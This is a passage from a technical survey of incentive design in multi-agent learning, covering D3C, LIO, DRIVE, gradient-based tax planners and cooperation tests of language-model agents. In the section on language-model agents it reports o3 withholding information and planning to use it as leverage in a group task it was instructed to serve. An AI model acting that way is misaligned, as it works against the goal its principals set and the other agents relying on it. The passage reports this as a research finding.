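The researchers suspect that the winning agents did well because they had learned to take turns cleaning and eating. An agent that only cleans adds little among altruists, who already clean, and one that only eats fails among free riders. Three runs are too few to establish this explanation, but it would be easy to test by measuring how often each agent changes tasks.

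### Language-model agents

Newer experiments have tested language models in similar situations, but none of those described here adjusts the agents' incentives by minimising the price of anarchy. D3C's tests used at most ten agents.

Goodyear and colleagues had 18 copies of GPT-4o choose routes on a network where the equilibrium payoffs are unique even if the game is repeated. Repeated games usually have many equilibria, which makes it hard to say whether agents have reached one. With a single benchmark, a test of learned incentives could separate the effect of new rewards from the effect of the agents' mistakes. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* changes the recommendations that learning drivers receive rather than their incentives, partly because road charges affect richer drivers less.

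*OpenSocialJax* (2026) assigns each copy of the language model GPT-6-Luna one of two roles in a game similar to Cleanup. The roles' prompts differ in a single line, which tells the agent either to care only about its own score or to care more about the group's total. The game rewards every agent individually. Schelling diagrams, which plot the payoffs of cooperators and defectors against the number of cooperators, confirm that the game is a social dilemma.

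The same check would be useful before any test of learned incentives, because a method has little room to improve results in a game where selfish agents already do well. The experiment also suggests that if a one-sentence prompt can make a language model cooperate, that prompt should be the baseline that a method for learning rewards has to beat.

However, instructions do not always work. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to maximise the group's revenue in a game. The group starts with 100 pieces of information, and each agent holds different ones. Agents can ask for pieces and send copies at no cost. Each agent always has two tasks. A task requires four particular pieces, and completing it earns that agent $10,000. Over 20 rounds, a program that always asks, sends and submits on time completes 204 tasks.

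An agent that cares only about its own revenue does equally well by sending or withholding pieces. Nobody sending anything is therefore an equilibrium, in which the group completes almost no tasks. If each agent starts with ten pieces, the chance that those ten are enough for a given task is about 1 in 19,000. The price of anarchy is very large, but sending becomes the better choice if agents care even slightly about the others' revenue, and D3C's starting weights would already be enough for this.

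Yadav and colleagues tested eight models, with five runs each. To find out why groups failed, they automated either the requests, so that agents only had to respond, or the responses, so that agents only had to ask and submit. They also tried a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent. The first three columns of results are percentages of the 204 tasks, and the last is the change in completed tasks compared with the normal game:

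| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic responses | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | +47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | +75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | +10% |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | +191% |
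| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | +20% |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when it received every piece it requested, but poorly when it had to send pieces to the other agents. It evidently understood the task but did not help. Of the private notes o3 wrote before acting, 39% included plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. The notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent pieces readily but was bad at requesting them and submitting tasks.

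The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that fail to cooperate, because it completed only 17% of the possible tasks with automatic requests. But in the normal game it answered 95% of requests truthfully and completed 50% of the tasks. It may have struggled with the number of requests, since unwillingness to help does not explain why it did so much worse when they were automatic.

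The study also found no relationship between a model's general capability and its group's performance, but eight models are too few to rule one out. All of them date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 to 100 tasks, but this was still only half of what was possible, even though the bonus rewarded helping. For GPT-5-mini, a three-line instruction to ask, send and submit promptly produced a gain of 99%, compared with 75% from the bonus. Part of the loss therefore came from how the agents understood the task, and changing the incentives may not remove that part.

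A task needs four pieces, and each payment is a tenth of the task's value, so the bonuses for one task can reach $4,000, or 40% of what it earns. Yadav and colleagues call the incentive small because of the size of each payment. The money also comes from outside the group, whereas under budget balance the agents that receive the information would have to pay for it.

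## Agents that learn to pay one another

D3C passes on a share of an agent's whole loss, whatever caused it. The bonus in Yadav and colleagues' experiment instead rewarded one action, sending a piece of information. Learning agents can also pay one another for particular actions and learn how much to pay.

*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) gave each agent an extra action that rewards another agent. These gifts could greatly improve learning in a game about harvesting a shared resource. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses gifts during training to make selfish agents more likely to settle on the better of several equilibria, after which the gifts can stop.

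Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with gifts that reduce the giver's own reward. The loss is immediate, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after many learning updates, usually several episodes later, so giving looks wasteful within a single episode.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed LIO (learning to incentivise others) to solve this problem. A LIO agent sets payments with a separate neural network, called its incentive function, rather than treating payment as one of its actions. It adjusts this function by calculating how the payments change what the other agents learn.

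### How LIO adjusts its payments

Let θⱼ be the parameters of agent j's policy and φᵢ those of agent i's incentive function. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. At every time step, agent i's incentive function takes in what agent i observes and what the others do, and sets a payment pᵢⱼ to each other agent j. Payments lie between 0 and a fixed maximum.
2. Each agent j adds the payments it has received to its own reward rⱼ, which gives rⱼ + Σᵢ pᵢⱼ. It then updates its policy to θⱼ′ = θⱼ + βgⱼ, where β is a step size and gⱼ is the gradient of this combined reward.
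3. The agents play a second episode with their new policies.
4. Agent i adjusts φᵢ to increase Rᵢ(θ′) − wLᵢ. Here Rᵢ(θ′) is its own reward from the game in the second episode, Lᵢ is the sum of the payments it made in the first, and w is the weight of this cost.

For the last step, agent i needs to know how a change in its payments would have affected its own reward. By the chain rule, the gradient is

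dRᵢ/dφᵢ = Σⱼ (∂θⱼ′/∂φᵢ)ᵀ ∂Rᵢ/∂θⱼ′,

summed over all the other agents. The first factor is the effect of agent i's payments on agent j's new policy, which follows from the update in step 2. The second is the effect of that policy on agent i's reward.

A LOLA agent can influence another agent's learning only through its own moves in the game, whereas a LIO agent can reward other agents through a separate channel, without having to change its own behaviour.

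### One update in a two-player dilemma

In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Yang and colleagues use, each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 3 and the other loses nothing. Cooperating therefore always lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2.

Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability 0.5, and agent 1 pays it 0.8 for cooperating and 0.2 for defecting. Cooperating earns agent 2 an extra 0.6 in payments but otherwise lowers its reward by 1, so the slope of its reward with respect to its probability of cooperating is −0.4. With β = 0.1, agent 2 lowers this probability to 0.46.

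If agent 1 had paid one unit more for cooperation, agent 2's new probability of cooperating would have been 0.1 higher. Each unit of probability is worth 2 to agent 1, so the gradient is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the cooperation payment and −0.2 for the defection payment. With a step size of 0.5, the payments change to 0.9 and 0.1. After another update they are 1 and 0, and any further increase in the cooperation payment makes cooperating the better choice for agent 2.

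Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents with exact gradients always end up cooperating in this game, but both the proof and their experiment on the game leave out the cost of paying.

Including the full cost would reverse the result in the example. Agent 2 cooperates half the time, so raising the cooperation payment by one unit costs agent 1 an average of 0.5 and brings a benefit of only 0.2. With w = 1, agent 1 would therefore lower its payment, although it could buy cooperation worth 2 for little more than 1. This happens because the gradient includes the whole cost of a payment but only the benefit from one learning step. Agent 1 raises its payment only if w is below 0.4, or below 0.004 if β is 0.001.

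Yang and colleagues found that training was sensitive to w. If w was too large, payments fell to zero before the agents could learn what effect the payments had. With w = 0, agents could keep making payments that served no purpose. Values of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well, so the giver counted at most a thousandth of what the recipient received.

### What LIO achieved in 2020

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best total reward, −2 per round. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent defected and rewarded the other for cooperating. The total was then about −3, better than the −4 of mutual defection.

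The second test was a game called Escape Room. An agent receives a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, which opens only if enough other agents pull a lever. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever or for going to the door while it is closed. The highest possible total reward is 9 with two agents, when one pulls the lever, and 8 with three agents, when two pull it. Over 20 runs, LIO agents came close to both totals, while ordinary learners ended up with negative totals. Learners with an added gift action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs.

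In another version of Escape Room, only the LIO agent could use the door, and its partner was an ordinary learner. The LIO agent learned to give the partner incentives to pull the lever, and their total reward again approached 9. LOLA with a gift action found the solution in only 2 of 20 runs. But the LIO agent's partner averaged less than 0 even with the incentives included, and it could have earned 0 by staying where it was. Yang and colleagues explain that the partner learned to pull the lever early in training and later explored so little that it could keep pulling even when the incentives no longer made up for the penalty.

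LIO also did well in a small version of Cleanup with two agents. Over five runs on each of two maps, the agents collected nearly as many apples as a team trained by a central algorithm to maximise the total. One agent cleaned the river, and the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Ordinary actor-critic agents also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

The researchers gave LIO's incentive function a direct signal of which agents had used their cleaning beam, which made it easier to reward the right action. For much of training, the apple eater rewarded successful cleaning more than shots that missed the waste. After 40,000 episodes it also rewarded misses, probably because its partner rarely missed by then and it had forgotten the difference.

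### A game that selfish learners can solve

The small Cleanup game turned out to be a poor test of whether D3C or LIO is better. When Gemp and colleagues repeated it, ordinary A2C learners with no payments or sharing reached nearly the best possible total reward, and D3C did too.

The ordinary learners in Yang and colleagues' experiment may therefore have fallen short because of how they were trained, not because their incentives conflicted. If so, LIO improved the learning more than it reduced the price of anarchy.

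Gemp and colleagues did not run LIO, because it needs access to the other agents' policies, which their software did not provide. Instead, they compared their learning curves with LIO's published ones. A useful comparison would run both methods with the same learning algorithm in a game where well-trained selfish agents still fail, such as the full five-player Cleanup.

### Shares compared with payments

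D3C and LIO both let agents change one another's rewards during training, but differ in what the agents need to know and try to improve. The table describes the reinforcement learning version of D3C.

| | D3C | LIO |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent adjusts | Shares of its whole reward | Payments for particular actions |
| What it must know about others | Their rewards and the shares it receives | Their actions, observations, rewards and policies |
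| Where the reward comes from | Other agents' rewards | New reward, with a small penalty for the giver |
| What it tries to improve | The trend in its own mixed reward | Its own reward from the game |

Yang and colleagues also tested a version of LIO in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their actions. It solved Escape Room with two and three agents, though more slowly. These agents still had to know what the others observed and earned, which the agents' owners may not want to reveal if they are competitors.

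Payments can be better targeted than shares. In the prisoner's dilemma above, sharing produces cooperation only if each agent passes on more than a third of its loss, as in Coins, and does so in every round, whatever happens. With payments, each agent offers the other slightly more than 1 to cooperate and pays nothing if the other defects. When both cooperate, the payments cancel out.

An agent that pays for actions has to recognise which actions help it. D3C does not need to do this, which is an advantage in games where cooperation takes a long sequence of moves and no single action is cooperative by itself.

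Unlike D3C, LIO is not budget-balanced. It creates the rewards that recipients receive, and Gemp and colleagues object that nobody explains where these rewards come from. In a simulation, the designer can add them, but when the agents have real owners, someone has to provide the money.

### When buying cooperation helps the group

A LIO agent pays other agents to increase its own reward, so its payments reduce the price of anarchy only when its interests match the group's. If there are two agents and the full payment is deducted from the giver's reward, the giver gains from paying for an action only if the action raises its own reward by more than it lowers the recipient's. Every such payment therefore increases the two agents' total reward.

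LIO's low cost weight removes this safeguard. Suppose an action lowers the recipient's game reward by 1.5 and raises the giver's by 0.5. A payment of 1.6 is enough to induce the action, and with a cost weight of w = 0.001 the giver counts that payment as only 0.0016. The giver therefore has reason to pay for the action, even though it lowers the two agents' combined game reward by 1.

The price of anarchy ρ also depends on who can pay. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total loss is 4 when neither agent pays and 2 at the optimum, so ρ = 2. If only agent 1 pays for cooperation, agent 2 cooperates and agent 1 defects. The total loss is then 3 and ρ = 1.5, which matches the experiment with one LIO agent and one ordinary learner. If both pay, both cooperate and ρ = 1.

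The form of the payment can also matter. In Nash Paradox with κ = 0.1, where opponent shaping achieved nothing, suppose agent 1 pays agent 2 a price p for each unit of x₂. Agent 2 then chooses x₂ = p/2, and agent 1's best offer is about 1.56. If both agents do this, each chooses 0.78 and has an original loss of 2.02, compared with 10 without payments and 1.9 at the optimum. They stop short of the optimum because a higher price would apply to every unit, not only the additional ones. If each agent instead offers a single sum for choosing √0.9 ≈ 0.95, the payment only has to cover the other's cost of 0.9, and both reach the optimum.

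In larger groups, agents may leave the paying to others. Suppose cleaning lowers one agent's reward by 1 and raises each of four others' by 0.3, a net gain of 0.2 for the group. None of the four would alone pay the cleaner more than 1 for a benefit of 0.3, so there is an equilibrium in which nobody pays. There is another in which each pays 0.26, because the total of 1.04 is enough and the cleaning would stop if any of them withdrew. Payments therefore add a better equilibrium without removing the worst one, so the price of anarchy stays the same. If all five agents shared their rewards equally, cleaning would be the better choice whatever the others did.

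*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) models people who choose how their learning agents pay one another, and calls a game "stable" if paying nothing is an equilibrium. The cleaning example is stable, but the prisoner's dilemma is not, since an agent that pays slightly more than 1 gains 2. In Yang and colleagues' Cleanup game, cleaning benefited only one other agent, so the experiment could not reveal this problem.

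Payments can even make a group worse off when the action being paid for harms someone outside the deal. If agent 1 gains 2 from an action that reduces agent 2's reward by only 1, agent 1 will pay agent 2 to take it, even if agent 3 loses 3. Agent 3 could prevent this by paying agent 2 more to refrain, but only if it can pay and notices the harm in time.

### Evaluations from peers

An agent can also tell others how their behaviour affected it, without predicting how those agents will learn from this. In *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations* (Hostallero, Kim and colleagues, 2020), agents signalled to one another how much they valued what had just happened. They gradually adjusted their rewards in response, which led them to cooperate more.

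According to Gemp and colleagues, these signals are based on the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the agent expected. Each agent gives the same average reward to every peer in a fixed group, so it cannot favour particular partners the way the candidates did when D3C divided them into two teams.

### Payments that follow the reward scale

A payment that works at one reward scale may be too small at another. If all rewards in the prisoner's dilemma become ten times as large, an agent has to offer more than 10 for cooperation instead of more than 1. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with DRIVE, a method that calculates payments from differences between the agents' rewards.

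An agent whose latest step went at least as well as expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward in the current stage of training and sends back the difference. The reporting agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. A neighbour takes the lowest difference it has calculated and subtracts it from its own reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose agent 1 keeps defecting against a cooperating agent 2. Agent 1 reports 0, and agent 2, whose average is −3, replies with −3. Agent 1's reward falls to −3 and agent 2's rises to 0. Mutual cooperation still gives each agent −1 and mutual defection −2, so cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other agent does.

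The full swap depends on agent 2's average being −3. If the agents have mostly cooperated, that average is close to −1, and a single defection earns agent 1 about −1, nearly the same as cooperating. DRIVE therefore barely punishes occasional defection.

The exchange balances between two agents but not in larger groups. If one defector exploits two neighbours, it loses 3 while each neighbour gains 3, so the exchange adds 3 units of reward.

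Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in a harvesting game with twelve. They compared it with ordinary learners, LIO, agents penalised for unequal rewards, and MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value. They ran each method 20 times. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE cooperated most in Coins and the harvesting game. MATE was slightly ahead in the harvesting game and DRIVE in four-player Coins.

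The researchers then changed the rewards during training in four ways: a steady rise to five times the original size, a decay to about 2% of it, a jump to at least ten times the original followed by further steps, and an irregular wave. DRIVE's cooperation hardly changed under the first three. Under the wave, it dropped when rewards were close to zero, because the dilemma almost disappears there, and then recovered. MATE got worse in nearly every case, while LIO maintained its performance in four-player Coins but not in the other games.

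Some of these failures follow from the settings. In the prisoner's dilemma, LIO could pay at most 3 and MATE's token was worth 1, so after a tenfold increase in rewards, neither could make cooperation worthwhile. A fairer test would also include versions of LIO and MATE that rescale their payments with the rewards. Altmann and colleagues cite D3C but did not test it.

DRIVE also depends on agents reporting their rewards. In the example, a defector that stays silent keeps its 0 instead of falling to −3, so it does better than if it cooperated and earned −1. Altmann and colleagues give payoffs in their appendix that show a silent defector escaping the penalty, although they argue that silence brings no stable advantage. Selfish agents that can choose whether to report therefore face the original dilemma again.

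### Rewards learned from ranked outcomes

Agents can also learn from an incentive that does not come from their peers. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) derived a shared reward from examples of how well a group coped with disruption.

They first recorded 500 episodes in which two agents moved at random around a grid with 16 apples. Halfway through each episode, some apples disappeared. The researchers then scored each episode by comparing it with an episode without the disruption. The score combined how much the agents ate, how many apples remained, how equally the agents shared them and how long they went without food. It used a harmonic mean, so a poor result on one measure lowered the whole score.

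Next, they fitted a reward function that gave higher totals to episodes with higher scores. They selected a weighted sum of six features, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance to the nearest apple. During training, every agent received this shared reward plus its own reward for eating.

The comparison covered random agents, selfish agents trained with PPO, and agents trained with QMIX, which maximises the total reward. Each of the 500 test episodes contained three disruptions: a loss of apples, slower regrowth, and a period in which one agent moved at random. With the learned reward, agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, less often than in any other group. They also ate more in total and made the apples last longer. Their resilience score was significantly higher than that of the random and PPO agents, but not significantly higher than that of the QMIX agents.

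A larger game with four agents and three trees gave similar results over 50 episodes:

| Training | Apples eaten | Steps before the episode ended | Episodes in which agents ate the last apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward plus own reward | 22.9 | 1,923 of 2,000 | 6 |
| Selfish PPO | 16.7 | 1,450 | 25 |
| Random actions | 14.5 | 760 | 50 |

The difference in resilience score between the learned reward and selfish PPO was not significant in this game.

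The shared reward avoids the problem of who should pay, because the designer supplies it to everyone. But it depends on the designer choosing a good score. Some of the reward functions Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried produced high resilience because the agents saved apples and ate very little, so the researchers also considered consumption, depletion and consistency when choosing the final version.

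They selected it from 27 combinations of reward function and fitting method, and its features already contained expert knowledge about the game. Versions that learned directly from the full state did worse, possibly because 500 episodes were too few. The experiments did not include agents that simply shared their rewards, so it is unclear whether the ranked examples work better than a fixed mixing matrix.

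## A planner that learns taxes and subsidies by gradient

When agents pay one another to cooperate, each may wait for somebody else to pay. A central planner that sets taxes and subsidies for everyone can avoid this problem. If the planner knows every cost function, it can find the best tolls with a linear program. Otherwise, it can start with poor incentives, observe how the agents respond, and improve them with gradient steps.

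### The two-level problem

The planner chooses incentives p, and the agents respond with an equilibrium x*(p) of the game that includes those incentives. The planner looks for the p that minimises

Φ(x*(p)),

where Φ is the social cost, meaning whatever the planner wants to reduce. The problem has two levels because the planner can judge an incentive only by working out where the agents' own game will end.

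If Φ is the total of the original losses and every p leads to a single equilibrium, solving this problem also minimises the price of anarchy, because the lowest possible total does not depend on p. If there are several equilibria, the planner must also decide which one to plan for.

Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, add a charge of pᵢxᵢ to each agent's loss. A positive pᵢ is a tax on each unit of agent i's action, and a negative pᵢ is a subsidy. In the two-agent prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 then minimises

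x₁² + (x₂ − 1)² + p₁x₁

and chooses x₁ = −p₁/2. A subsidy of 1 per unit therefore leads both to cooperate at 1/2, the social optimum. A planner who knew the losses could set this subsidy at once.

### The hypergradient

The hypergradient is the slope of Φ(x*(p)) with respect to the incentives. It accounts for how the agents' equilibrium shifts when the incentives change.

Let Gᵢ(x) be the slope of agent i's original loss in its own action. At an equilibrium where no agent is at the limit of its range, the charge exactly offsets this slope for every agent:

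G(x*(p)) + p = 0.

Differentiating with respect to p gives

DG · Dx* + I = 0, so Dx* = −(DG)⁻¹,

where Dx* describes how each agent's action responds to each incentive, DG how each agent's slope changes with each action, and I is the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the hypergradient is

(Dx*)ᵀ ∇Φ(x*) = −((DG)⁻¹)ᵀ ∇Φ(x*).

In the two-agent example, DG has 2 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so one more unit of tax lowers an agent's action by 1/2. The slope of the total loss in xᵢ is 4xᵢ − 2, and multiplying it by −1/2 gives the hypergradient, 1 − 2xᵢ. For selfish agents, xᵢ = 0 and the hypergradient is 1, so the planner lowers p and pays a subsidy.

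DG is difficult to obtain because it contains second derivatives of the agents' private losses, which the agents may not know or may not want to reveal. With 100 agents, the matrix has 10,000 entries, and the planner would have to estimate them again whenever behaviour changed.

### Differentiating through the agents' learning

A planner can avoid this by using the agents' next learning step in place of the equilibrium. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a planner the method that LIO agents use to set their payments. The planner calculates how different incentives would have changed the agents' latest updates, and how those changes would have affected the next result.

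In the two-agent example, an agent with learning step α moves from x to x − α(2x + p). One more unit of tax lowers its next action by α and would lower its action by 1/2 once it had fully adjusted. With α = 0.01, the planner accounts for a fiftieth of the eventual effect, with the correct sign.

The planner no longer needs second derivatives of the losses, but it does need the agents' policy parameters and gradients. Yang and colleagues suggest that it could instead train models that imitate the agents' observed behaviour.

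The planner was tested on larger versions of Escape Room, the game in which some agents pull a lever so that others can leave. With five agents, two of whom had to pull the lever, the planner's score approached the optimum of 26. That optimum is the 30 earned by the three who leave, minus 2 for the agents at the lever and slightly more than 2 for the payments to them. With ten agents, five of whom had to pull the lever, the score approached the optimum of 40.

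A planner trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved the game in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the search for the planner's settings. Like agents that learn to give gifts, the planner had trouble because its payments changed behaviour only in later episodes.

The learned planner also did well in a two-agent version of Cleanup, but Gemp and colleagues found that well-trained selfish agents can nearly solve such a game by themselves.

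The most complex test was a simulated economy in which agents with different skills gather materials, trade them and build houses. The planner set tax rates for seven income brackets and returned the revenue to all agents in equal parts. Its score was total income multiplied by a measure of equality. Over four runs, the planner scored higher than both the ordinary reinforcement learning planner and a fixed copy of US federal tax rates. Equality was lower than under the federal rates, but the less skilled agents still had higher incomes because there was more trade.

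One training run shows the danger of planning only one step ahead. By episode 1,300 the planner had taxed skilled agents so heavily that incomes were almost equal after redistribution. It scored highly because the agents had not yet adjusted. They then worked less, and output reached its lowest point near episode 8,900. The planner later changed the rates, and output recovered.

### Pricing externalities on a slower timescale

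Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, charge each agent for its externality, the part of its effect on the social cost that its own loss leaves out:

eᵢ(x) = ∂Φ/∂xᵢ − ∂ℓᵢ/∂xᵢ.

After each round, the planner moves the incentive a fraction β of the way towards this value:

pᵢ ← (1 − β)pᵢ + β eᵢ(x).

In the two-agent example, eᵢ = 2xᵢ − 2. When nobody cooperates, the externality is −2, so the planner begins to subsidise cooperation. As the agents cooperate more, the externality shrinks in magnitude, and it equals the incentive when p = −1 and x = 1/2.

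If the incentive equals the externality, an agent's loss including the incentive has the same slope as the social cost. The conditions for an equilibrium are then the same as those for a social optimum. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that exactly one such incentive exists if the social cost is strictly convex and each incentive leads to a unique equilibrium that varies smoothly enough with the incentive.

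The hypergradient method has no such guarantee. Suppose the planner in the example starts with a subsidy of 5 and cooperation cannot exceed 1. Both agents cooperate fully, for a total loss of 2. A slightly smaller subsidy would not change their behaviour, so the hypergradient is zero and the planner keeps the subsidy at 5. The externality at full cooperation is 0, so a planner that prices externalities would keep reducing the subsidy until the agents responded. Maheshwari and colleagues describe a game with two roads in which nearly all the points where the hypergradient method can stop are inefficient.

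To calculate an externality, the planner needs the slope of each agent's loss at its current action, but no second derivatives. If each household's private cost of using electricity depends only on its own consumption, and the social cost is the sum of these private costs and a public cost, the private costs cancel, so the planner needs only the slope of the public cost.

The planner also has to change the incentives more slowly than the agents learn. For example, in round k, the agents might take steps of size k^−0.6 and the planner steps of size k^−0.9. After 1,000 rounds, the agents' steps are about eight times as large as the planner's. The agents therefore stay close to equilibrium as the incentives change.

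Convergence needs a separate proof from the optimality of the stopping point. The proof requires that the agents would reach equilibrium under any fixed incentive and that the slow movement of the incentives is stable. Maheshwari and colleagues prove convergence from any starting point in certain games where agents respond to a weighted sum of their neighbours' actions. For road traffic with many drivers who each have a negligible effect on congestion, they prove it only for tolls that start near the optimum.

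### Following the gradient of social cost alone

The method of Vasileiou and colleagues, the social-gradient flow, omits the matrix Dx* altogether and changes the incentives at the rate

dp/dt = ∇Φ(x*(p)).

The planner raises the tax on an agent's action if more of that action would raise the social cost, and raises the subsidy if more of it would lower that cost.

In the two-agent example, this gives dp/dt = 4x − 2. Since x = −p/2, the right side is −2p − 2, and a planner that starts at 0 follows p = −1 + e^(−2t):

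| Time | Incentive p | Cooperation of each agent | Total original loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −0.63 | 0.32 | 1.14 |
| 1 | −0.86 | 0.43 | 1.02 |
| 2 | −0.98 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The incentive settles at −1, the subsidy that leads both agents to cooperate at 1/2.

Externality pricing produces the same path here because, at an equilibrium inside the agents' range, pᵢ = −∂ℓᵢ/∂xᵢ, so eᵢ − pᵢ equals ∂Φ/∂xᵢ. The two rules differ only when the agents are away from equilibrium or at the limits of their range.

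The social gradient works without Dx* because of an assumption called strong monotonicity. It requires vᵀ(DG)v to be at least a fixed positive multiple of ‖v‖² for every vector v. Roughly, each agent's own action must affect the slope of its loss more strongly than the other agents' actions do. Along the flow, the social cost changes at the rate

∇Φᵀ Dx* ∇Φ = −vᵀ(DG)v, where v = (DG)⁻¹∇Φ.

This is negative unless ∇Φ is zero, so the social cost keeps falling whatever the exact entries of DG are.

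The social gradient does not always give the direction of steepest descent in social cost. Suppose an extra unit of its own action raises each agent's slope by 2. An extra unit from agent 2 raises agent 1's slope by 1, while an extra unit from agent 1 lowers agent 2's slope by 1. If only agent 1's action is too high, a planner following the social gradient would tax agent 1 and leave agent 2 alone. A planner following the hypergradient would also subsidise agent 2 at half the rate of the tax, because more action by agent 2 discourages agent 1. The two directions are 27 degrees apart, but both lower the social cost.

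Strong monotonicity also ensures that each incentive leads to only one equilibrium. The four drivers don't meet this condition because they choose between separate routes and can have several equilibria. The social cost must also be strongly convex, which rules out Nash Paradox. In that game, the total loss has zero slope at the selfish equilibrium, so a planner that starts without incentives never introduces any. But with κ = 0.1, any small initial subsidy would grow until both agents chose 0.95, the best outcome for the pair.

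While the agents are still learning, the planner uses their current actions instead of the equilibrium. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that the actions and incentives still converge to the social optimum if the agents' learning rule would reach equilibrium under every fixed incentive and the planner's steps shrink faster than the agents' steps. The planner has to reject any update that would move the incentives outside a certain region. It must know this region in advance, and the region depends on the agents' private losses, so the planner still needs some information about those losses.

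The region may also be small, because it contains only incentives whose equilibrium has a lower social cost than any joint strategy on the edge of the agents' range. In the two-agent example, with cooperation between 0 and 1, the lowest social cost on the edge is 1.5. The selfish equilibrium has a social cost of 2, so the theorem does not cover a planner that starts there, even though the flow reaches the optimum.

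The planner also has to know the slope of the social cost. In the two numerical tests, with five and two players, the social cost was the squared distance from a target known to the planner. The method converged from all 100 starting points in the five-player test. But to minimise the price of anarchy, the planner has to use the sum of the agents' losses as the social cost, and calculating its slope requires the private information that the method was meant to do without. The method is easier to use for a public goal that the planner can measure itself, such as total emissions.

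### Who pays for the subsidy

At p = −1, each agent in the example cooperates at 1/2 and receives 1/2 from the planner. Its net loss is 0, compared with 1 when both were selfish, so the two agents gain 2 in total. Half of that gain is the planner's payment, and the other half is the fall in the agents' original losses. If somebody has to provide the planner's money, the agents and the planner together gain only 1.

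Sharing losses equally leads to the same behaviour without outside money, and each agent bears a loss of 1/2. A planner can match this by charging each agent a fixed fee of 1/2, which doesn't affect how much the agents cooperate.

The fee has to be compulsory. If agent 2 stays in the scheme and keeps cooperating at 1/2, agent 1 can leave, stop cooperating and reduce its loss from 1/2 to 1/4. In the simulated economy, the planner returned all taxes to the agents and needed no outside money, but there too the agents could not refuse to pay.

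### A network that designs games

The methods so far adjust the incentives for one game at a time. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, train a neural network to design incentives for a whole class of games. The network takes a description of a problem and outputs the payoffs of a modified game. A second network, pretrained and kept fixed, predicts the equilibrium of that game. The gradient of the planner's loss at this equilibrium passes back through the second network to adjust the first.

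Thoma and colleagues use correlated equilibria instead of Nash equilibria, because a game can have several Nash equilibria and a small change in payoffs can make one disappear. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action at random and privately recommends to each player its part, and no player gains by choosing differently. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to follow the recommendation before they see it. Any weighted average of two such equilibria is also an equilibrium, so the researchers can select the most random one, which has maximum entropy. This equilibrium is unique, and it has a usable gradient almost everywhere if the equilibrium condition allows players a small gain from deviating, here up to 0.01.

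Planning for this equilibrium does not guard against the worst one. Suppose two players each get 10 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. In the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium, both choose A 36% of the time and both choose B 53% of the time, so each gets 4.15 on average. In the worst equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability 1/11 and gets only 0.91 on average. A planner that uses the maximum-entropy equilibrium would calculate a ratio of 2.4 between the best payoff and the equilibrium payoff, but the price of anarchy, which uses the worst equilibrium, is 11.

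The researchers trained one network for each of three tasks, using two-player games with up to 16 actions per player:

- Contract design: an employer pays two agents according to an outcome and cannot see what either of them did. The measure is the change in the employer's average payoff, so higher is better.
- Inverse equilibrium: the network has to create a game whose equilibrium matches a given target. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target, so lower is better. A game that makes all actions equally likely scores 0.400.
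- Machine scheduling: two players choose machines for their jobs, and the network taxes their choices. The measure is the change in the time at which the last machine finishes, so lower is better. A typical job takes about 1 unit of time.

The table compares results at the equilibrium the second network predicted with results at the equilibrium an exact solver found. The last column shows how much a local search improved the exact result.

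| Task | Equilibrium | Predicted | Exact | Exact, after local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract design | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Contract design | Coarse | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Inverse equilibrium | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 | 0.133 |
| Inverse equilibrium | Coarse | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.028 |
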